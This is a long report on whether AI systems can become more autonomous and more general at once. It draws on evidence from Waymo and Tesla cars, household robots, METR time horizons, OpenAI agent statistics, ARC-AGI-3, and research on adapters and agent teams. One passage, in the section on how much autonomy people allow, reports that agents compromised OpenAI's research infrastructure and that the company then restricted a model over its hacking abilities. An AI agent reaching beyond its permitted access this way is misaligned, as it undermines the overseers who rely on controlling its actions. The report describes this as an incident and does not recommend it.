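Waymo, owned by Alphabet, puts nobody at the wheel but limits where its cars may go. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas in November 2026, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metropolitan areas. There were about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in roughly 20 cities worldwide at the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted by Salvador (2026) in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*.

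In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

People still help the cars from a distance. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February, or one for every 43 vehicles. They worked about 11,760 hours a week in total, roughly one hour for every 34 rides and 340 miles, whereas a conventional taxi needs a driver for every hour it is on the road. The agents give advice but do not directly control the car, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. Some belong to a team that deals with collisions, the police and towing.

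These figures measure staffing rather than interventions, and an agent might answer one question an hour or fifty. In February Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often people intervened, where they worked and how long the connection to the car took. The office argued in its report that cars with nobody inside need much stricter standards for remote help than cars with a human backup. Removing the driver thus makes the remaining supervisors more important, even though there are far fewer of them.

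Waymo compared its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
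| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human crash rate varies more than threefold between these cities, while Waymo's highest rate is only about 1.7 times its lowest. Waymo's performance seems to have carried over well to Austin and Atlanta, where it has driven least, although the Atlanta figure is based on only about seven crashes.

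Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, but independent research also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers overall, and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small because Waymo had only just begun operating there. The much better figure later reported for Austin measures injuries rather than all reportable crashes, so comparing the two can't show how much the cars improved.

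All these comparisons apply only to the places where Waymo drives. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmarks also leave out freeways, where its cars have recently had the most trouble.

### The withdrawal from freeways

Until November 2026 Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 5 November three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone in California. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

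On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesman called the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in the three other areas where it offered them, which the ban did not cover, but continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides that year.

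A freeway is in some ways easier to drive on than a city street, since it has no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. But a construction zone can change the lanes overnight, and a car at freeway speed has less time to work out what has happened. The operating domain had been defined by road type, and the trouble came from an uncommon situation on that type of road. The world-model theorem allows for this weakness, in which an agent can do well on most goals without having learned about rare events.

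Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they do not raise its injury rate, however close the cars came to the workers. Regulators who relied only on crash statistics would have missed the problem until a crash occurred.

The episode also shows a drawback of using the same driving software everywhere. An improvement made in one city can help in all the others, but a fault can spread to them too, whereas one human taxi driver's misreading of a construction zone doesn't affect how other drivers behave. That is a good reason to stop in Phoenix after an incident in San Francisco. Waymo kept its cars autonomous by shrinking their domain, and put people back at the wheel where it still wanted to test a larger one.

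### Driving almost anywhere with a person watching

Tesla has taken nearly the opposite approach with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system on the SAE scale. Owners can use it on most kinds of road, including in cities where Tesla has not prepared a taxi service, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla also has a robotaxi service, which began in Austin in 2025, so it is trying to move from a broad supervised system to driverless operation.

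Wayve, a London company, has been testing how well a single driving model works in different places. During 2025 it took its cars through dozens of cities in Europe, North America and Japan, with a safety operator on board. Its software learns to drive from camera and other sensor data without relying on detailed maps of each city. These trips are evidence that driving skill transfers to unfamiliar streets, but because an operator was ready to take over, they don't show that the cars could have driven alone.

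Supervision makes it much easier to offer a driving system in many places. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an attentive driver corrects nearly all of them. Many people would find it useful, and its maker could sell it across a continent. A driverless fleet using the same system and covering four million miles a week would make 4,000 dangerous mistakes a week. The driverless product would need to be far more reliable than the supervised one, so readers can't tell which company has the more capable system from where each operates.

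A maker that gradually reduces supervision as its system improves also faces a problem, because drivers may get worse at supervising as mistakes become rarer. IIHS notes that watching a partly automated car is monotonous, which tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. A driver who has seen 10,000 good miles may be less ready for the next mistake than one who has seen ten. The driver and car together may therefore not become safer at the same rate as the car alone.

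*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Waymo called the plan of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". The remark was plainly aimed at Tesla, and Waymo has a commercial reason to make it. But Waymo does identify the central problem, which is that if most of the difficulty lies in rare situations, a system that drives well nearly everywhere may still be far from driving alone anywhere. Tesla hopes that cars driven by customers in many places will encounter those situations sooner than a smaller fleet in mapped cities would. Both companies could be partly right, since Tesla could collect examples of unusual road layouts sooner and still have to prove that its cars handle such layouts reliably.

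### Whether each new city takes less work

At any one time, driverless cars cover fewer places than supervised ones. Waymo's history suggests this trade-off isn't lasting, because the company seems to have added places without putting drivers back or accepting more crashes. According to IIHS, Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started a small service in Austin in 2024. By November 2026 it served at least 13 areas, still with nobody at the wheel on city streets.

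New areas now open quickly, too. Waymo admitted its first invited riders in Dallas and Houston in February 2026 and opened both services to everyone in August. In July it was still preparing to drive without specialists in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and by mid-November it was offering rides in at least Denver and Las Vegas.

Faster expansion could mean that Waymo's cars needed less preparation for each new city, or that the company had more money, cars and staff and prepared several cities at once. Deciding between these explanations would require the number of supervised miles, hours of mapping and hours of staff time that went into each city before its first driverless ride. If the thirteenth city took a tenth as much of this work as the third, most of the skill would have transferred, whereas if it took just as much, the expansion would have come from greater resources. IIHS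 points out that federal rules do not require companies to report their mileage or whether a person was supervising, and Waymo volunteers only its driverless miles.

The crash rates also can't tell us how much extra work each city needed. Waymo reviews its system before it lets the cars drive alone in public, so a city that needed a great deal of extra work and one that needed hardly any should both look safe after opening. The similar rates in the table are good evidence that the system reached the required standard in each city.

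Waymo brings back human specialists when it changes something important, such as the city, the type of road or the vehicle, which shows where it thinks transfer is incomplete. In July it began driving Hyundai cars autonomously with a specialist present, although its other cars had been driving alone for years. In Dallas it started service on city streets and planned driverless freeway tests as the last step before offering freeway rides, even though it already carried passengers on freeways in five other areas. The specialists may be needed because the software performs worse after a change, or they may be a precaution while engineers find out whether it does. Waymo has also announced plans for Singapore, London and Munich. Singapore and London should be harder tests of transfer than another American city because people there drive on the left.

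The ratio of remote agents to cars would be another useful measure if companies published it regularly alongside the number of requests for help. Waymo's ratio of one to 43 covers a single month. If the ratio kept falling as the company added cities, operational autonomy and generality would be improving together. A rise each time it entered a new kind of place would mean that broader operation needed more oversight.

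### Robots that generalise and robots that keep going

Robot researchers face the same choice. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, trains models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In two studies from 2025, it tested different properties.

In April it described π0.5, which it tested on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data. That data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, data from other robots, and pictures and text from the web. Performance in new homes improved as the number of training homes rose. With about 100 of them, the model did nearly as well as one that had also trained in the test homes, so the extra local examples added little. The public data on cars lack this comparison.

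The robot still made mistakes, both in deciding what to do next and in its movements, so the gain was more in generality than in operational autonomy. Nobody had to collect new demonstrations for a new home, but someone would still have wanted to watch the robot in case it broke something.

In November the company published π*0.6, which aimed to make robots reliable enough to keep working. Engineers tuned a general model separately for tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. The model first learned from demonstrations, then practised by itself, with people taking over to correct some of its mistakes. During practice, a second model estimated whether each action had brought the robot closer to finishing. Training used those estimates to favour the better actions, which is a form of RL.

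On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent on most of the tasks. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

Throughput is a better measure than success rate alone for a machine that works unattended, because it also counts time lost to slow movements and repeated attempts. A robot that makes 30 attempts an hour and succeeds at 80 per cent of them finishes 24 tasks, while one that makes 15 attempts and succeeds at 96 per cent finishes about 14. But throughput does not measure the consequences of failure. If a person has to clear up after each failure, the first robot needs six visits an hour and the second fewer than one. Anyone judging autonomy therefore needs the throughput,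 the success rate and the number of interventions.

The two results came from stages of one approach, though they look like a trade-off between working in many homes and working for long hours. The tuned robots began with the general model's skills, and people supplied extra demonstrations and corrections only for the tasks that had to run reliably. Tuning on one task may have weakened others, as it did for Liu and colleagues' text agents, but a company can keep the original model and tune a separate copy for each job. One robot could then make espresso reliably and another could handle laundry reliably, but neither would have both skills, and each new job would still take practice and human correction. Each job would have to require much less of both before this approach could produce a general robot that works unsupervised.

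### Liability, regulation and the cost of mistakes

Factors other than technology, such as liability, could produce even a clear pattern in which broad systems have supervisors and narrow ones do not. With a level 2 system, the driver is responsible for the driving, so the maker can sell it widely while it still makes mistakes. At level 4, there is no driver to take that responsibility, so the company has a strong reason to operate only where it has tested most. Two companies with equally good software could therefore choose very different operating domains because they expect to pay for different accidents.

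The law can also hold back a system that works. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recount that Audi presented a level 3 system for traffic jams in 2017, with a maximum speed of 60 kilometres per hour, but struggled to sell it because there was no clear legal framework. The United Nations adopted rules for such systems in 2020, at first with the same speed limit, and Japan approved a Honda system later that year. The speed limit on those cars was partly a legal decision, so it isn't a reliable measure of what their software could do.

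The cost of mistakes probably matters more than either. Suppose that supervising a task costs $1 and that a machine fails once in 1,000 attempts. If a failure means a broken cup worth $10, supervision saves at most one cent per task, so the machine works alone. If a failure means a collision costing $500,000, the expected loss is $500 per task, and an equally reliable machine is worth supervising even if the supervisor prevents only 1 per cent of failures.

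This is part of the reason robot vacuum cleaners work unattended in millions of homes that their makers have never seen, while driverless taxis stay in approved areas. A robot vacuum cleaner has a narrow task but can work in a very wide range of homes, which is acceptable because getting stuck under a sofa harms nobody. A taxi in an unfamiliar town might need the same kind of skill at coping with new surroundings, but to a far higher standard.

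Waymo's withdrawal from freeways helps to separate some of these causes. It had to stop in California, but no ban required it to stop in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, so regulation alone can't explain the withdrawal there. The company may have doubted its software, feared the consequences of an accident, or wanted to reassure other regulators, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. More useful comparisons keep the task, the law and the consequences of errors the same and change only how familiar the surroundings are. Physical Intelligence's tests with and without data from the same homes come closer to this than any comparison between Waymo and Tesla.

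## Software agents: how long they work alone and on how many kinds of work

The same language model can repair a web server and then draft a grant report without retraining. A driverless taxi keeps to its operating domain, but people give language models almost any job they can describe in writing. Software agents are therefore a better test than cars of whether the broadest systems also need the least help. The best-known measure of how far models get on such jobs comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

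### What a time horizon measures

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes without help in half of its attempts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that length means the time a human professional needs, not the time the model spends. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes.

METR gives each model a large set of tasks with known or estimated human times, then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

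p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Nobody could sensibly leave a model alone with 27-hour tasks, since it would fail half of them. If b is 0.86, the same model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. The curve may not hold that far out, but it gives an idea of how much the time a model can work alone depends on the reliability the user needs.

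METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives comparable figures for some older models:

| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

All four, like the models now at the top of METR's chart, are general-purpose models that people also use for letters, translation and homework. Such models have held the record in software since METR began keeping it, whereas the machines that worked alone in Go and driving were specialized.

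### The rate is firmer than the level

A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly a tenfold increase each year, but 27 hours is only about five times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a year earlier. METR has added harder tasks since the older estimate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The older estimate could also be off by a factor of two in either direction.

Changing the set of tasks can change a model's time horizon substantially. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the larger set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

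*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

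Time horizons can also double at a steady rate while the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete rises unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time they take humans. On the same 228 tasks, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but climbed steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent doublings may represent more progress than some earlier ones.

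### Horizons in other fields

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long horizon on them is weak evidence of breadth. In 2025 METR estimated horizons in other fields from existing benchmarks. Horizons for maths contests and science questions were of roughly the same order as those for software. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing, were about 40 to 100 times shorter. On OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, the typical task took a person under two minutes, and the best systems of the time failed more than half.

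Most people find filling in a form easier than debugging, but a model that learned from text and code has had far less practice at reading a screen and clicking the right button than at working with code. METR (2026) still warned, in a note on the limits of its method, that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude.

Computer use has improved a lot since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its autumn 2026 model, scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task in the company's simulations. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The new version of the benchmark has different tasks, so these scores can't be converted into a time horizon to compare with the 2025 estimate. But the results do show that a model can now work for most of an hour on the kind of task where models used to fail within two minutes.

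Progress has still probably been uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three metrics, with the acceleration concentrated in programming and maths. Laboratories have targeted both fields, which are convenient for RL because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on work without such answers.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

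Automatic tests can miss most of what a colleague would care about in a piece of code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) described an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that worked on real issues in software projects and resolved 38 per cent of them according to automatic tests. METR then reviewed submissions by hand for missing tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and brittle code, and found that none of those it reviewed could be merged as it stood. That model is long out of date, but the gap between passing a test and finishing a job remains.

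METR's November 2026 update included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same summary rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR's staff. Either way, models have improved, though METR gives no time horizon in hours for this kind of work.

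Epoch AI ran a stricter test that month, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for an agent that has to check its own work, and it resembles the trouble models have judging their own answers in training.

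The standard was high, the test covered one small organisation, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard, so "none" doesn't mean "useless". But a manager who receives a report that is two thirds as good as it should be has to read all of it to find the faults, so the work still needs supervision.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI has better data than most on real work, because its researchers use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often agents finished what researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

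| Estimated human effort | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If success falls by the same amount each time task length doubles, the October figures imply a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80 per cent success. The horizons he estimates from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. He got the METR figures by converting scores on a general index of capability, and the conversion may account for some of the gap.

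Naam concludes that the famous charts are wrong. It is more likely that the two kinds of hour are different.

METR's human testers usually started a task without prior context. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a horizon to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do, and warns that they would get less done in eight hours than an experienced employee would. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take a newcomer ten. Real tasks also come with vague instructions and unwritten preferences. In OpenAI's count, a single intervention disqualifies an attempt.

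The rise between March and October also needs careful interpretation, because OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Better choices by people could account for part of it. OpenAI's earlier report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that success rates on tasks with known outcomes generally rose from January to July, for both shorter and longer tasks. Those rates included attempts in which people had helped, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

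### Games without instructions

Office work is long and poorly specified, but little of it is truly new. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is nearly the reverse. It consists of small turn-based games that require no language or specialist knowledge. The player gets no instructions or help and has to work out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The test therefore measures unaided learning and the ability to handle novelty together.

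Finishing a level is not enough for full marks. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player took, compared with a strong human playing for the first time:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a cap.

If the person needed 20 actions and the model needed 40, the model gets 25 per cent for that level. A model that needed 200 gets 1 per cent. Blind trial and error therefore scores almost nothing, even when it eventually solves the level.

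At launch, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent. Later the same year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 99.9 per cent. Under this scoring, the model must have been about as efficient as the human baseline on nearly every level.

The improvement over older models is harder to judge. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart were tested under less favourable conditions. Preserving reasoning is a fair method, and products such as ChatGPT may also do it. But part of the improvement could come from the program around the model, as with the harnesses that Jin, Hu and colleagues optimised. The ARC Prize team called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning,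 but cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence.

If a model can master unfamiliar games almost perfectly and its successor still can't produce a report that Epoch AI would accept from an employee, then novelty alone is no longer the main obstacle to working unaided. One plausible obstacle is the lack of a clear signal of success, though the reports also need far more background knowledge. In a game, the player soon learns whether a level is complete, and a wrong move does little harm. A model writing a research report gets no such signal.

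### How much autonomy people allow

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but records of use also depend on how much freedom users give it. A user may restrict a capable agent out of caution, or leave a weak one running because its mistakes do little harm.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were learning to trust the agent with work it could already have done. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, having moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. The 25 and 45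 minutes are the agent's own working time, so they can't be compared with METR's horizons.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity Anthropic saw through its API. Health care, finance and other fields had much smaller shares. This could mean that agents do worse in those fields, or only that programmers adopted them first and can undo an agent's changes with one command.

Companies that build agents for customers set stricter limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners, found that 68 per cent of agents in use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Most builders relied mainly on people to evaluate the results, and reliability was their biggest difficulty. A ten-step limit is a design decision in Feng and colleagues' sense, and an agent stopped at ten steps might have been able to complete a hundred. The survey is also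 a year old, and several generations of models have come out since.

People in AI laboratories now supervise many agents at once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Nobody can follow every action of four agents, so researchers supervise each one less closely, somewhat as remote helpers supervise Waymo's cars. Long running times don't prove that the agents did useful work, however, and interviewees complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgment about research.

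Cost also limits the use of agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices. OpenAI can afford that, but many employers would find it cheaper to have a person do the job, even if an agent could do it well alone.

Greater ability can lead a company to permit less autonomy. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service in which models trained. On 7 August it added restrictions because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59 per cent the following week. Usage figures from that week would have been a misleading measure of the model's ability, because it was restricted for being riskier to leave alone, not for working less well alone.

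### Across generations and within one model

From one generation of models to the next, autonomy and generality have increased together. Time horizons on software tasks have lengthened, computer use has improved, unfamiliar games have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved, and designs for evaluations have improved. Developers did not have to sacrifice one field for another, at least among the fields these tests cover. This is strong evidence against the claim that autonomy and generality cannot increase together.

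It is weaker evidence that breadth *causes* autonomy, because newer models also had more computing power, better data and more RL, any of which could raise both. Comparing models of the same generation helps a little. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, yet Astra scored 17 points lower on the staff work. So two models can be about equally broad by the usual tests and still differ a great deal in how much of their work someone has to redo.

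A given model still works longest without help mostly on tasks where a program can check the result. This is partly because developers can use RL more easily on such tasks, and partly because an agent that can run the tests itself will catch some of its own mistakes. The pattern also partly reflects what can be measured. It is hard to put a time horizon on work that nobody can score, so the longest measured horizons were always likely to be in checkable fields.

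OpenAI's breakdown by type of work doesn't fit the rule neatly, because code is supposed to be the field where results can be checked. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. A test for correct output covers only part of what serving code must do, since the code also has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter and more repetitive. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to compare tasks that are equally long and need equal knowledge of its systems, but differ only in whether the agent can check its own result.

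## Designing systems to be both autonomous and general

### Where to spend human effort

Developers rarely have enough human labor to supervise every task they want a system to do. They can use the labor they have to choose broad training data, build varied environments, write verifiers, or make examples of the exact task they care about.

When a program can check the work, a verifier is usually the best choice. Liu and colleagues' training run in ALFWorld included about 19,000 attempts. Grading them by hand at one minute each would have taken about 320 hours, and the next run would have needed grading too. Qi and colleagues found with their puzzles that accurate checking also improves what a model learns. But a program that checks code or arithmetic can't check a treatment plan.

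Varied environments probably come next. He et al. found that adding new environments helped more than adding tasks or attempts, and randomly changing what an agent reads is an easy substitute. This evidence comes from fairly small models, however. Examples of the target task are most useful when the developer knows the task in advance. Small amounts of human data can also keep self-play from becoming repetitive.

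Training on one field can badly damage a model's other abilities, and mixing in general examples is an easy way to protect them. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for one field each, with and without general examples of the kind used to train the original model. The original model had scored 48.9 on chat.

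| Field | Own-field score, field examples only | Own-field score, general examples added | Chat score, field examples only | Chat score, general examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 33.6 | 41.9 | 15.7 | 40.9 |
| Code | 50.0 | 49.3 | 26.4 | 40.1 |
| Tool use | 44.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 39.3 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 | 19.8 | 38.1 |

The general examples recovered more than 60 per cent of the lost chat score in every case and lowered the score in the model's own field by at most 2.3 points. The examples already existed, so they required little new human work.

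### Adding skills to a general model

Instead of retraining a whole model for each task, developers can freeze it and train a small addition, called an adapter. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, LoRA changes the output to

(W + BA)h,

where B and A are two thin matrices and training changes only those. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 weights has about a million numbers, while B and A together can have about 16,000.

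Freezing most of a model's weights limits forgetting. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT, an early language model, on four classification tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points when training updated every weight, and by 0.6 points with LoRA, which freezes most of them. But average accuracy at the end was 64.5 per cent with full training and 59.5 per cent with LoRA, so the LoRA model may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

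Training on new tasks can overwrite an adapter if every task uses the same one. *Latent-LoRA* (Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 varied language tasks with T5-Large, an older Google model. In this table, forgetting is the average drop from a task's best score to its final one.

| Method | Average final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 8.6 | 48.4 |
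| One adapter per task, all added together (O-LoRA) | 27.9 | 17.2 |
| One adapter per task, with a trained router (GainLoRA) | 46.8 | 2.1 |
| One adapter per task, with a statistical router (Latent-LoRA) | 48.6 | 0.01 |

A router chooses which adapters to use, so nobody has to tell the model what kind of task it has. Latent-LoRA's router works as follows:

1. The model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and software averages these lists over each training example.
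2. For each task, the software fits a few bell-shaped clusters to the averages.
3. When a new input arrives, the software calculates how well it fits each task's clusters and turns the results into probabilities that add up to one.
4. The model blends the adapters in those proportions.

Learning a new task barely affects the old ones, since training never changes an old adapter or the part of the model that produces the averages. The router prevents most of the forgetting. When Azghan and colleagues added all of Latent-LoRA's adapters together without the router, forgetting was 12.9 points. They expect the router to work less well on tasks whose inputs look alike, such as judging the tone of two kinds of review. They tested no model above 13 billion parameters.

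This is strong evidence that separate adapters can preserve skills, but not that they can transfer them. Each of the 15 tasks still needed its own labelled examples, and an adapter that never changes can't improve when the system learns something related.

Morrison and colleagues applied the same idea with much larger additions. They trained separate "experts" for maths, code, tool use and safety, then combined them in one model with a frozen expert from the original. A router gives each expert a weight for every word or part of a word. The combined model averaged 49.1 over seven kinds of test, compared with 45.3 for training the original model on one field after another and 47.8 for retraining it on all the fields together. Only a full retraining that also repeated an earlier, larger stage of training scored higher, at 50.5.

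The main benefit is easier maintenance. A better code expert raised the combined model's code score by 16.5 points, and no other category fell by more than half a point. However, the model needs nearly all its experts active at once, since its average score dropped to 38.8 with only two. Improving the original model would also mean retraining every expert.

### One agent or a team of specialists

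In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could be fully general without any single general agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. Some of these services would develop new ones. If a client had a task that no existing service could do, the development services would design, build and test a new service for it, and that service would not need to be able to learn other jobs.

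Drexler's example of a bounded job is translation. A translation system may need broad knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it only has to turn one text into another. He thought that such services would be easier to control than one agent that keeps rewriting itself. Engineers could test each part separately, limit its information and memory, compare rival versions, and use one system to look for faults in another. He also thought that people would have little practical reason to build the single agent, because the services could already do everything useful that it could.

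Developers have kept part of this design, since they still separate building a model from using it. But they have mostly built single models that translate, write code and do much else. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) helps to explain why. The specialist models it tested typically did no better than generalists in the specialists' own fields. Specialising an agent's instructions may work better. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the right to work on finance questions, and specialists often outbid a generalist that had every tool. The paper attributes this to the generalist's instructions, which had to cover too many jobs. However, winning more bids doesn't show that the specialists gave better answers.

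Teams have another possible advantage on long jobs. An agent's accuracy usually falls as the text it has to keep track of grows. Splitting the job gives each agent a fresh start, but some information gets lost whenever one agent summarises its work for the next. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this with an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds 400 tokens of text, and each handoff has about a 2 per cent chance of ruining the job. With their illustrative figures for how fast accuracy falls, the chances of finishing without a mistake are:

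| Transactions | One agent | Agents that each handle five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of loss for a real model on a ledger task and predicted that a team would do better beyond about 10 transactions. The team did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions. Anchan and Sen didn't test fewer than 20, so the exact crossing point is unconfirmed, and they tested only one model on one task.

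Teams can also look better because they use more computation. When *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave a single agent and teams the same amount of thinking, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless it used its context poorly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also matched computation, across 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. The best team scored 81 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent.

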